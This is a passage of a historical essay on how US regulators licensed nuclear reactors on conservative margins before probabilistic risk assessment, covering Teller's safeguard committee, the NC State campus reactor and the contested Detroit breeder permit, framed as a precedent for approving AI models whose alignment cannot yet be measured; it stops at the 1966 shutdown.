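# How nuclear reactors were licensed on conservative margins before probabilistic risk assessment, and what this suggests for AI

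## What the first reactor regulators had to decide

From 1947 to the mid-1970s, American regulators approved nuclear reactors without being able to calculate how likely a serious accident was. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that also ran the country's nuclear weapons program, licensed civilian reactors from 1954 until January 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. For each application, AEC officials had to decide whether the proposed reactor would be safe enough for the people living near its site. They had very little operating experience to go on, so they relied on pessimistic assumptions, distance from towns, layers of protective equipment and expert opinion.

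People who have to approve advanced AI models now face the same kind of decision. Developers release these models before anyone can reliably measure their alignment, or how closely a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and overseers intend. Reactor licensing is a useful precedent for them because officials spent two decades deciding whether to license a hazardous technology before anyone could reliably measure its risks, and later studies checked some of their decisions.

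### Where the heat and the hazard come from

A nuclear power station makes electricity much as a coal station does, by boiling water to make steam that turns a turbine. The heat comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom breaks into lighter fragments and gives off heat and a few more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. In a water-cooled reactor, the type that American utilities came to prefer, the water around the fuel carries the heat away and helps keep the chain reaction going.

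The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a government estimate of accident risks, describes a typical plant of the early 1970s. Its fuel is about 100 tons of uranium, held in metal rods half an inch thick and 12 feet long. Several hundred bundles of these rods stand in a steel vessel full of water. The plant produces about 3,200 megawatts of heat, from which it generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, enough for a city of half a million people. The early power reactors had roughly a tenth of that output. Such a plant cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because only 3 to 5 percent of its fuel is uranium-235, which is too little for a bomb.

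The hazard comes from the fragments, or fission products, which are intensely radioactive. They include iodine, the gases krypton and xenon, and solids such as cesium and strontium. Many decay within minutes or hours, but a few take years. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the core of a 1,000-megawatt plant holds about 8 billion curies of radioactivity (one curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second). About 98 percent of it stays inside the fuel as long as the fuel stays cool. A large share can escape only if the fuel melts, which happens at around 5,000°F (2,760°C).

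That danger remains after the reactor is shut down. Control rods can stop the chain reaction quickly, but the fission products go on decaying and giving off heat. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter in an engineering handbook, puts this heat at roughly 7 percent of the reactor's previous power at the moment of shutdown, about 2 percent an hour later and 1 percent after a day. For the 3,200-megawatt plant, that means about 224 megawatts at first and 32 megawatts the next day. The heat remains significant for weeks or months. If nothing carries it away, the fuel can melt even if the operators shut the reactor down correctly.

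Four barriers stand between the fission products and the public:

- The fuel pellet, a hard ceramic, keeps in most of the solid fission products.
- The cladding, a thin metal tube around the pellets, keeps in the gases as well, as lecture notes from MIT explain.
- The coolant system, made up of the steel vessel and its piping, holds the high-pressure water and whatever leaks into it from damaged rods.
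- The containment, a strong and nearly leak-tight building around the reactor, catches what escapes if the piping fails.

Engineers call this use of successive protections defense in depth. Its weakness is that one event can threaten several barriers at once. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks or a valve sticks open, and the hot water flashes into steam and pours into the containment. The coolant system has already failed, and decay heat begins to damage the pellets and the cladding. Designers therefore added engineered safeguards, such as emergency cooling, water sprays and filters, to limit an accident once it had begun. When the AEC reviewed a reactor, it had to judge whether this equipment would work in conditions that nobody had seen.

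### An agency with two duties

In 1946 Congress gave the government a near-monopoly over atomic technology and set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it. Private companies could not own reactors until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to industry. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to the Cold War. Forecasters saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first and gain the prestige.

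Under the new Act the AEC kept its weapons work and gained the duties of promoting a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards. Members of Congress saw the conflict between these duties and considered splitting them between two agencies. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) gives practical reasons why they did not. Few people understood reactors, and two agencies would have competed to hire them. Legislators also expected that separate agencies for developing and restraining the technology would work at cross-purposes while it was still immature.

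The AEC's leaders openly leaned toward light regulation. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, warned his colleagues in early 1955 that a great benefit to mankind might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." For reactors still in the research and demonstration stage, which included every early power reactor, Congress had used the Act to limit the AEC to the minimum regulation that would still protect public health and safety. Pressure to build reactors quickly continued. In 1956 two Democratic members of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC proposed that the government itself build six pilot plants, and their bill failed narrowly.

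The AEC still cared about preventing accidents, partly because it wanted nuclear power to succeed. Its officials, like the industry's leaders, understood that one disaster could set nuclear power back by many years. Its duties to promote and regulate the technology conflicted in doubtful cases, where a stricter safety decision would have delayed or ended a project. Walker and Wellock, who wrote as historians on the NRC's staff, conclude that the two duties proved incompatible in one agency and that the AEC gradually lost public trust because it favored its military and promotional work.

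### Permission to build, then permission to run

Congress divided licensing into two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit and, once it had built the plant, for an operating license, which allowed it to load fuel and start the reactor. The current U.S. Code still provides for the construction permit, under *Construction permits and operating licenses*.

The AEC applied different tests at the two steps. Before licensing operation, it had to find that the plant would give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." For the construction permit, the AEC wrote a looser test into its own rules. An applicant who could not yet supply all the technical information could still receive a provisional permit if the AEC had enough information to give "reasonable assurance" that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site "without undue risk" to the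 public. The applicant would supply the missing information later, and the AEC would judge the final design later too.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in a dispute over a reactor near Detroit. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that reactor designs were changing quickly and that engineers might solve open problems later, perhaps during construction. By then the AEC had used the procedure for all nine provisional permits it had granted for developmental power reactors. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, had told Congress in early 1956 to expect this. Mazuzan and Walker report that the AEC did not consider the conditional permit ideal but saw no way to write firm standards for reactors still in development.

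Critics attacked the two-step license from opposite sides while Congress was debating it in 1954. Industry witnesses complained that a company might spend heavily on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. Senator Hubert Humphrey argued that once the AEC had let a company spend the money, it would come under considerable pressure to grant the license. Both objections arose because the company had to make its most expensive commitment before the AEC made its most demanding safety finding. On paper, the AEC could always refuse the second license, and the applicant built at its own risk. But the wording of the statute could not settle whether officials would in practice refuse a finished plant.

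Neither "reasonable assurance" nor "undue risk" was defined by a number, so regulators had no stated level of risk to compare a proposed reactor with. They had to judge how much assurance was reasonable and how much risk was undue.

### Who judged, and on what evidence

A small group of people decided whether to license each reactor. The applicant submitted a report on the hazards of its design and site, which the AEC's staff reviewed first. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts whose forerunner dated from 1947, then made its own review. The commissioners made the final decision after receiving advice from both.

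The AEC had few people to review reactor safety. When it placed its hazards reviewers in its new licensing division in 1955, there were only one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. The group grew to fourteen professionals within a year. The members of the ACRS were part-time consultants with other jobs. They held seven full meetings between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, while their predecessors had held twenty in the previous six years. Expertise was so scarce that for about a year C. Rogers McCullough, a chemist on leave from Monsanto, was both chairman of the ACRS and deputy head of the division whose work the committee was supposed to check independently. Mazuzan and Walker note that this arrangement worried some of the committee's members.

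These reviewers also had no standard reactor design to work from. In January 1955 the AEC invited companies to propose demonstration plants, and it received four proposals, each for a different design (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*). A group led by Commonwealth Edison wanted to build a boiling-water reactor near Chicago, in which the cooling water turns to steam inside the core. Yankee Atomic Electric proposed a pressurized-water reactor in Massachusetts, which keeps that water liquid and uses it to boil a separate supply. A public utility in Nebraska chose a reactor that used sodium as the coolant and graphite to slow the neutrons. A group led by Detroit Edison planned a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. A rule about pipe breaks written for one of these reactors might be of little use for another. The AEC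 wanted this variety because nobody yet knew which design would produce cheap power, and fixed standards could have ruled out the best one.

Regulators also lacked basic engineering facts. Walker and Wellock list some of the open questions: how radiation changed the materials inside a reactor, how long steel and other metals would last under stress there, how water reacted with uranium and aluminum, and how to limit radiation exposure after a large accident. The AEC drew confidence from the good safety record of the government's experimental reactors. But those were mostly small machines under the AEC's own control, so their record was weak evidence about the safety of large commercial plants run by utilities.

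So the reviewers judged each application on its own facts. McCullough acknowledged to Congress in 1956 that, given the technical uncertainties and limited experience, deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment."

### Two ways to test a design

Engineers have two broad methods for making that judgment more rigorous. In deterministic analysis, they assume that a chosen accident happens and check whether the plant can withstand it. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they list the ways an accident could unfold and estimate the frequency and consequences of each.

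An imaginary reactor has one main coolant pipe and two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the fuel covered if the pipe breaks. A deterministic analyst assumes that the pipe breaks and one pump fails to start. Using pessimistic figures for the heat of the fuel, the analyst calculates that the other pump must deliver 1,000 gallons a minute. The regulator then requires a pump that delivers 1,500. The extra 500 gallons a minute are a conservative margin, a deliberate gap between the calculated need and the regulator's requirement, meant to cover what neither the analyst nor the regulator knows. The regulator can pass or fail the plant without anyone estimating how often pipes break.

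A probabilistic analyst has to say exactly that. Suppose the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the fuel loses its cooling once in 10 million years:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

If both pumps draw power from one cable that fails once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both pumps rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and the accident becomes eleven times as frequent. This is called a common-cause failure, because one shared fault disables several protections at once. A deterministic check that assumed only one failed pump would have missed it. A probabilistic estimate can include it, but is only as good as the failure rates and the list of shared faults it uses.

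The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by its consequences, and used car accidents as an example. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, which gives 50,000 deaths a year. By the same arithmetic, an accident that kills one person every year carries the same risk as one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years, although the commission acknowledged that the public regards the second as worse.

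The figures for cars came from counting. Regulators in 1955 had no reactor accidents to count, and they lacked component failure rates and a worked-out method for combining them. Waiting for experience would not have helped much. By 1975, American commercial water-cooled reactors had run for a combined 200 years or so without melting any fuel, but that record could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only meltdown rates above roughly one per 67 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors could expect three meltdowns every two years.

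The AEC's reviewers worked deterministically, so their conclusions depended heavily on which accident they assumed. They usually assumed the worst one they found believable, which they came to call the maximum credible accident. This choice still involved a judgment about probability, because a reviewer who required a design to withstand one accident and dismissed another as incredible had judged the second to be much less likely. But the reviewer didn't have to write down a probability that others could check.

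## The campus reactor in North Carolina and the worst believable accident, 1947–1953

The practice of judging a reactor by its worst believable accident began with the Reactor Safeguard Committee, which the AEC set up in June 1947. The AEC then owned every American reactor and wanted outside experts to check the designs its laboratories and contractors proposed. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, chaired the committee for six years. He later said it was about as popular as a traffic cop, and some of his friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. Mazuzan and Walker report that the commissioners welcomed the committee's technical advice but decided for themselves how to weigh safety against the progress of the AEC's programs.

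### Trials on paper

Other industries had made their products safer by trial and error, but Teller thought this was too dangerous for reactors, so "the trials had to be on paper." A mistake in making a car might kill up to ten people, he wrote, and a mistake in an airplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a reactor that released its radioactive contents in a bad location could endanger a whole city.

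The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to add safety equipment that would rule it out. Its members then tried to think of a plausible mishap worse than any the designers had discussed, and if they could, they judged the analysis inadequate. Teller recalled that in most cases the discussion made people reasonably cautious, and the committee could then advise the AEC that the reactor would be safe enough. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, adds in *Part II* of the agency's short history of the North Carolina reactor that designers could also satisfy the committee by showing that their design would limit the damage. The "plausible mishap" soon became known as the maximum credible accident.

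Engineers used an imagined accident to set the dimensions of the containment building for a small Army power reactor. The Army's contractor, Alco Products (1955), treated containment as the most important protection because the site was close to Washington. Its engineers calculated that an accident could release at most 7.4 million BTU, or about 2,200 kilowatt-hours. Almost all of that was heat stored in the reactor's water, and a surge in the chain reaction would add very little. The engineers designed a steel shell 60 feet high, 32 feet across and seven-eighths of an inch thick to hold all of that energy.

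The first engineer on Teller's committee told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and that nobody could establish them for reactors this new. He resigned after the first meeting, citing other duties. The committee went on without him and relied on theory because it had no experience to use.

His objection had some force, because engineers can only try out on paper what they know how to calculate. McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for a 1955 conference in Geneva, gave a formula for decay heat:

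decay heat = 0.07 × normal power × t^(−0.2)

Here t is the time since shutdown in seconds. A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts would still produce about 11,000 kilowatts after ten seconds and 1,800 after a day. Engineers could use such figures to estimate how fast uncooled fuel would heat up. But the three authors did not know whether melted uranium would react violently with water. They knew that the reaction would give off heat, probably more than the surge that had melted the fuel. The reaction's speed depended on how finely the metal broke up and mixed with the water, and they wrote that much remained to be learned about this.

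By 1951 the AEC had turned Teller's procedure into a required document, the hazards summary report. In it, designers described the reactor and its site, the operating plan, the safety mechanisms and the disposal of radioactive waste. They listed every hazardous feature they knew of, with the experiments, calculations and assumptions they had used to evaluate it. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material would escape if their precautions failed, and what damage it would do. For the site, they reported where spilled liquids would drain, what earthquakes of various strengths might do and how the weather could endanger people nearby. They counted the population within the possible hazard radius and named any vital factories, defense installations and public services there.

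Teller's committee could decide without a formal meeting if neither the report nor the AEC staff's comments on it raised new problems. Otherwise, it called in the designers. ORNL, the AEC's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, noted in its report on an experimental aircraft reactor that the AEC had to approve such a report before any new reactor could run. The requirement helped reviewers because designers had to write down their assumptions, which others could then dispute. Designers did not have to include an estimate of how likely any accident was.

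### A circle of empty land

The early government reactors had no containment buildings, so the committee relied on distance. By 1948, according to Mazuzan and Walker, it had a rule of thumb for the area around a reactor that the operator should control. The committee set the rule out in a 1950 report known as WASH-3:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius of the area in miles, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a reactor of 10,000 kilowatts, the square root of P is 100 and the radius is one mile. For a plant of 3,200 megawatts, the typical size by the early 1970s, the radius is about 18 miles. The area grows in proportion to the power, so the smaller reactor needs about 3 square miles of land and the larger one about 1,000, roughly the land area of Rhode Island.

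The committee assumed that half of the reactor's fission products would escape and drift away in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and for the time people would need to leave. Even so, a person at the edge of the circle would receive 300 roentgens over the whole body, a dose that can kill. The margin therefore lay in the size of the assumed release, since the dose the committee was prepared to accept was not cautious.

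A "hazard area" lay outside the circle. People could live there, but it was to contain no large town or important industrial center. The committee considered the remaining danger tolerable, partly because it thought a major accident was unlikely in a well-designed and carefully run reactor, though it gave no figure for the likelihood. It declined to set the outer limit by formula because local weather, terrain, water and earthquakes changed the hazard from one direction to another. The AEC first adopted a formal method that took account of containment in its 1962 siting rule.

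### A reactor for students

By the same formula, a 10-kilowatt reactor needs a radius of 167 feet, which would fit on a college campus. In March 1950 Clifford Beck, a physicist at North Carolina State College in Raleigh, proposed a 5-kilowatt reactor for teaching and research. In *Proposal of a Nuclear Reactor at North Carolina State College*, Beck (1950) wrote that he expected building it to take eight to ten months and cost $150,000.

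AEC officials were delighted. The NRC's *Part I* (2014) explains that the news in September 1949 of a Soviet atomic bomb test had strengthened those in the AEC who wanted to release reactor secrets to American industry, and Beck had given them a concrete reason to do so. They told him they were "practically unanimous" that the AEC would approve his reactor, although they had not yet settled how to make it safe. The college wanted to put bomb-grade uranium in a building open to visitors in the middle of a busy campus. In the reactor's first year of operation, more than 6,000 people visited, and the only guard was a physics student with a guest book.

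Teller's committee asked the college for a hazards summary report covering a runaway, or sudden surge in the chain reaction, and a large release of radioactive material after a fire, an earthquake or sabotage. The report also had to cover leaks and accidental exposures in ordinary use.

The college dealt with the runaway mainly by choosing a "water boiler," a reactor whose fuel is a uranium salt dissolved in water. If the chain reaction surges, the liquid heats up and expands, more neutrons escape without splitting uranium, and the reaction slows without anyone touching the controls. Engineers call this effect a negative temperature coefficient, and people at the time believed it made the reactor "student-proof." McCullough, Mills and Teller valued such built-in stability above any control system. They wrote that "a mere gremlin" could upset an ordinary machine that depended on its controls,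 but only a Maxwell demon, an imaginary creature that defeats the laws of physics, could make a sufficiently stable reactor misbehave. To discourage sabotage, the college added interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and a shield of extremely dense concrete.

Timing was a harder problem, because the college needed approval before it could commit its money but did not yet have a complete design to approve. The AEC therefore gave its approval in two steps. First, it had the college resolve the most important safety issues before construction began, and then agreed by contract to supply the enriched uranium. Second, it withheld the fuel until the college had answered every outstanding question and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The AEC later used much the same sequence for power reactors, issuing a construction permit and then an operating license. In Raleigh the second step was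 easy to enforce, because a reactor without fuel is harmless and the government owned all the fuel.

The project took much longer than Beck had expected. NC State University's *History of the Nuclear Reactor Program* dates the first contract to June 1950 and the completion of the building to November 1952, and puts the total cost of the building and reactor at $630,000. The fuel arrived on September 3, 1953, and the staff started the first chain reaction two days later.

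They had planned that start in detail. North Carolina State College's *Procedure for Critical Experiment*, written that July, predicted that the reactor would need 715 grams of uranium-235, give or take 50, to sustain a chain reaction. The staff would begin with 400 grams and add 100 at a time. After each addition they would count neutrons for several minutes and plot 1/C, where C is the count, against the mass of uranium. The count climbs steeply as the reactor approaches a self-sustaining reaction, so 1/C falls toward zero. Suppose it had fallen to half its original value at 400 grams and to a quarter at 600. A straight line through those points reaches zero at 800 grams, so the staff would know roughly how much uranium the reactor needed well before they had added that much. They would add only small amounts over the last 5 percent.

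The procedure put one person in charge and required that person to do nothing by hand. Anyone who thought a step was unsafe could ask the group to discuss it before going on. Whoever added fuel had to be ready to remove the same amount immediately.

This was learning by experience, as the engineer who resigned had wanted, and it was safe because the staff could reverse each step. According to the procedure, the negative temperature coefficient would prevent any hazard even if they overshot. Neither condition would hold for an accident in a large power station. A 3,200-megawatt plant has 320,000 times the power of the Raleigh reactor, and nobody could study a meltdown there by melting the fuel a little at a time.

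The college shut its reactor down in June 1955 because the vessel and cooling coils had corroded. In less than two years it had produced 60,000 kilowatt-hours, equal to 250 days at full power. The committee had been concerned about leaks from the start, so corrosion was a foreseeable fault, but the self-limiting physics that had made the design so attractive could not prevent it.

### "Acceptable calculated risk"

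By the time of the Geneva conference, the AEC had merged Teller's committee with another panel to form the ACRS. McCullough, Mills and Teller, all members, told the conference that absolute safety was impossible and that reviewers could only reduce the hazards to an "acceptable calculated risk." Despite the word "calculated," they acknowledged that deciding what was acceptable took a certain amount of judgment, because there had been so few accidents to go on.

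They could calculate the possible harm much better than its likelihood. In a year, a 250,000-kilowatt reactor would build up about 100 kilograms of fission products. Spread evenly, that was enough to contaminate a layer of air one kilometer deep and 1,000 kilometers on each side to the maximum level then considered tolerable. Even an accident that killed nobody might require evacuating a large city or abandoning a major watershed. They also drew a moral distinction between reactor workers, who had knowingly accepted the dangers, and the reactor's neighbors, who had not. Protecting the neighbors was a "mandatory moral obligation."

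The authors warned above all that reactors were "deceptively safe." A reactor would run away only after several serious mistakes in planning or operation, so it would usually work without trouble and its operators would come to trust it. Over a long enough time, though, people would make those mistakes. The authors thought exceedingly good luck explained why no one had yet died in a runaway. They wanted operators to be as careful after ten years of safe operation as on the first day.

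### Who decided what was credible

In 1955 the ACRS had fourteen members and a secretary. They came from universities, chemical and oil companies, an insurance company and the Weather Bureau. The main strength of the procedure was that such a mixed group could think of more ways for a reactor to fail than its designers could alone. But the members had no written test for whether an accident was credible, and their answer could change as they learned more.

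At Hanford, in Washington State, the AEC made plutonium for weapons in reactors that dated back to the war. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the committee's alarm in 1950 at new evidence that a runaway there might be more powerful than anyone had imagined. Its members pointed out that engineers in other fields routinely estimated probabilities, and said they would stop worrying if someone could show that the chance of a disaster at Hanford was one in a million. General Electric, which ran the reactors, tried to make such estimates but had too little operating experience and computing power, so the committee kept to its worst-case method. Eight years later a member of the ACRS remarked that the ACRS still assumed a maximum credible accident in every case and had never analyzed the probability of one.

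Some of the early protections worked even against accidents that nobody had thought of. The radius formula assumed that half of the fission products were already in the air, however they had got there. But Alco's engineers had sized their steel shell for the largest release of energy they could find, so an accident they had missed might break it. As designers relied less on distance and more on equipment, they depended more on having anticipated every accident. They could also miss minor mishaps that could become serious. General Electric argued in the 1960s that the AEC's chosen accidents left these out. In 1979 one such mishap, a small leak, led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

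## The Detroit breeder reactor: a permit granted before the evidence, 1956–1972

In August 1956 the commissioners approved a power reactor that the ACRS, which could only advise them, had declined to call safe. The applicant was the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and equipment makers that Detroit Edison had assembled. It wanted to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo.

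### A reactor that makes more fuel than it uses

Neutrons leave a splitting atom at about 10,000 miles per second. In most reactors, water or some other material slows them to about one mile per second, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. A fast breeder omits this material, because keeping the neutrons fast leaves more of them to spare. Its core is surrounded by a blanket of uranium-238. An atom in the blanket that absorbs a neutron turns into plutonium, which can also fuel a reactor. In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court said the reactor designed for Lagoona Beach would produce about 1.2 times as much fuel as it consumed.

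Water would slow the neutrons, so the designers chose liquid sodium to carry away the heat. Sodium conducts heat well and boils at such a high temperature that it doesn't need to be kept under high pressure. But it can burn or explode on contact with air or water, and it becomes radioactive inside a reactor. The designers therefore put a second loop of sodium between the core and the steam generators, so that water from a leaking generator would react only with sodium that was not radioactive.

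The ACRS worried most about the core. The reactor in Raleigh had slowed down as it heated up, but experiments on EBR-I, a small breeder that the AEC had run in Idaho since 1951, showed that heat could sometimes speed up its chain reaction. On November 29, 1955, according to Mazuzan and Walker, scientists studying this effect raised the power while sharply cutting the coolant flow. They knew the fuel might melt and planned to stop the reactor quickly, but the operator misunderstood the order and inserted the slower control rods. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown, but part of the core had melted. The incident took two seconds. Analysts later concluded that the fuel rods had bowed in the heat, which sped up the reaction.

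Melted fuel was another danger. A fast reactor needs no water to sustain its chain reaction, so fuel that melted and ran together might start a second, more violent surge. Wayne Jens, a physicist on the company's team, calculated that an accident in which the sodium boiled away and the blanket squeezed the core together would release as much energy as five tons of TNT. The containment could withstand an explosion of 1,000 pounds of TNT, a tenth as much, although the figures are not strictly comparable because some of the energy in Jens's accident would have been heat rather than blast. The Supreme Court said the containment could withstand any explosion that the expert witnesses considered at all likely, so its adequacy depended on which accidents they found believable.

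The site gave little protection in the event of an accident. The AEC eventually licensed the reactor for 200 megawatts of heat. Under the safeguard committee's 1950 formula, a reactor of that size needed a controlled circle 4.5 miles in radius, or 63 square miles. The company had 900 acres, or 1.4 square miles.

### What the ACRS advised

On June 6, 1956, the ACRS wrote to the AEC's general manager that it had "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. The committee knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe. It asked for a program of experiments that would, among other things, clearly demonstrate that the new design could not have the instability seen in EBR-I. It also wanted proof that falling pieces of a melted core could not collect into a critical mass, and that the containment would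 survive if they did. The committee could not say whether the answers would come before the company's planned startup in 1959 or 1960, even if the AEC sped up its research. The AEC was designing a larger experimental breeder, EBR-II, but did not expect to run it before 1959.

The letter was unanimous, but ACRS members differed in how hopeful they were. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC staff that he was about 95 percent confident that the experiments would provide the assurance needed. He said some of his colleagues were as low as 50 percent. Some also wanted the company to build a prototype at a remote site first, whatever the experiments showed.

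Brooks, one of the optimists, gave the best argument for a prototype. In a technology so new, he wrote, "there are likely to be serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers." A surprise might be a seemingly trivial detail that affected safety. Engineers needed a working prototype to find the questions they had not thought to test by experiment. Brooks did not say whether the AEC should issue the permit. He thought the ACRS should take the most cautious position and leave the commissioners to decide what probability of an accident to accept, given the program's national importance.

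### Three votes to one

The AEC's licensing staff, under Harold Price, accepted the ACRS's list of problems. Price told the commissioners that people differed only in their "degree of optimism or pessimism" about solving them. In July the company had promised to run many of the tests the ACRS wanted. The staff admitted that the design was a scale-up "of unprecedented magnitude" from EBR-I and that further research was unlikely to rule out a meltdown. Even so, they believed the containment would hold the maximum credible accident, and they recommended a permit.

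When the commissioners met in early August, Thomas Murray asked McCullough, the ACRS's chairman, whether the committee had changed its view. McCullough said no, and Murray said he was therefore opposed. A week later McCullough told his ACRS colleagues that the exchange had not been clear-cut. He thought the AEC's promise to link its own breeder research to the project was "temporarily a happy solution," as Mazuzan and Walker report.

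Harold Vance, a former car company executive, argued for approval. He acknowledged that the AEC ordinarily had to be satisfied about safety before it let a company build. "It may be some time before reasonable assurance can be obtained," he said, and waiting might delay a very important program. He thought the chances of solving the problems were very good. Because newspapers and members of Congress had already questioned the reactor's safety, he also insisted on putting the word "conditional" in the permit, although the AEC's rules made every such permit conditional. Chairman Lewis Strauss and Willard Libby agreed with him. The fifth commissioner was too ill to take part. Murray asked that the press release mention the split vote, and the other three refused.

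Vance's reasoning did not fit the AEC's own rule, which required "reasonable assurance" even for a provisional permit. Vance had said such assurance might be some time away, so he was relying on a forecast about research rather than a finding about the reactor.

### A withheld report and the reforms of 1957

By then the dispute was public because of what two commissioners had told a House subcommittee in late June. Strauss, who wanted to show that private industry was making progress, mentioned that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Murray, who wanted more money for research, read out the ACRS's conclusions. Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, asked for the full report. The AEC sent it on condition that the committee keep it "administratively confidential,"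 and Anderson sent it back. The AEC also refused the governor of Michigan's request for a copy.

The AEC's officials wanted the report kept confidential because they feared that outsiders would misread a single document from an unfinished review, and that advisers would be less frank if they expected their advice to be published. But Price had already given the company a copy in mid-June. The commissioners learned of this in the fall, released the report in October and told the Joint Committee that it had been a mistake to ask for confidentiality.

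Anderson ordered a study of the AEC's licensing and turned its suggestions into a bill with three main changes:

- The ACRS would become a body established by law, with up to fifteen members, and would have to review every application for a power reactor.
- The AEC would have to publish the ACRS's reports on those applications.
- The AEC would have to hold a public hearing on every reactor application, even if nobody asked for one.

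The AEC opposed all three. In December 1956 it had tried to avoid mandatory hearings by agreeing to publish its staff's analysis and give notice before it issued a permit. Price argued that mandatory hearings would waste time and that ACRS reports were "written by technical men for the use of technical men." Most ACRS members also did not want their reports published routinely. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC muted its objections because Anderson attached his changes to a bill it badly wanted, the Price-Anderson bill, which provided government insurance for reactor accidents. Congress passed the combined bill in August 1957.

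Publication may have done the harm that the AEC predicted. Brooks gave his percentages in a private meeting, and he might have been less willing to reveal his colleagues' doubts in a public document. But under the old system, the people living near the reactor did not officially know that the ACRS had any doubts. After 1957 the commissioners could still overrule the ACRS, but they had to do it in public. Congress did not change what an applicant had to show at either step.

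### The unions go to court

On August 31, 1956, three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their motives were partly political, since they supported the Democrats and publicly owned power, while the AEC under Strauss favored private utilities. But they did not oppose nuclear power. Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, said that if the facts showed the reactor to be safe, it would have the unions' blessing.

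The AEC granted the hearing, its first on a reactor's safety, but let construction continue. Seventeen witnesses testified between January and August 1957. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the company, proposed testing the finished reactor with an oscillator, a device that slightly raises and lowers the rate of the chain reaction so that engineers can measure the response. He said tests at 50 to 100 megawatts would reveal an instability that would appear only at 300. Manson Benedict of the ACRS agreed that such tests could give a safe warning, but wanted to delay them until someone had explained what went wrong in EBR-I. Four other ACRS members stood by their 1956 letter under questioning, but noted that research had advanced.

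The AEC made the hearing harder for the unions. Price warned AEC consultants that they might break conflict-of-interest laws by testifying voluntarily. The AEC later narrowed the warning, but no atomic expert volunteered to appear for the unions. Halfway through the proceedings, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, argued that the AEC could no longer judge the case independently. The Joint Committee declined to authorize the money.

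The commissioners confirmed the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. They admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a large release, but they still found reasonable assurance "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit." Sigal argued, much as Senator Humphrey had in 1954, that the investment would create irresistible pressure to let the reactor run. The commissioners called this "quite absurd," because the company had knowingly accepted the financial risk.

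In June 1960 an appeals court sided with the unions, two to one. The majority held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and also needed "compelling reasons" to put a reactor near so many people. Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, thought officials had to be free to proceed step by step in such an uncertain field. He refused to believe they would call a reactor safe without scientific evidence just to rescue its investors.

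A year later the Supreme Court reversed the decision, seven to two. Justice Brennan held that the AEC could leave its definitive safety finding until the second step, and that the law did not require compelling reasons for the site. Everyone agreed that the AEC had no legal right to consider the company's investment. Brennan listed the checks that remained, including judicial review, a hearing each time the company wanted to raise the power, and a public ACRS report, which the 1957 reforms had introduced.

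Brennan also noted that the Joint Committee had never proposed changing the two-step procedure, and took this as a sign that Congress accepted it. Anderson had already objected to that argument, writing to the government's lawyer that the committee had held back its criticism only because the case was in court.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought Congress had meant safety to be settled before construction. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." Officials would feel that pressure too, because "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

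### The loose plates

The company started the reactor in 1963 and ran it at less than 1 megawatt of heat through 1965. In December 1965 the AEC licensed it for 200 megawatts, and by July 1966 the operators had worked up to 100. They noticed abnormal temperatures and rearranged some of the fuel to investigate. On October 5, 1966, while they were raising the power again, radiation alarms went off and they shut the reactor down. It had been running at 30 percent of full power according to the engineer Nick Touran (2022), and at 50 percent according to *Meltdown Proof*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety.

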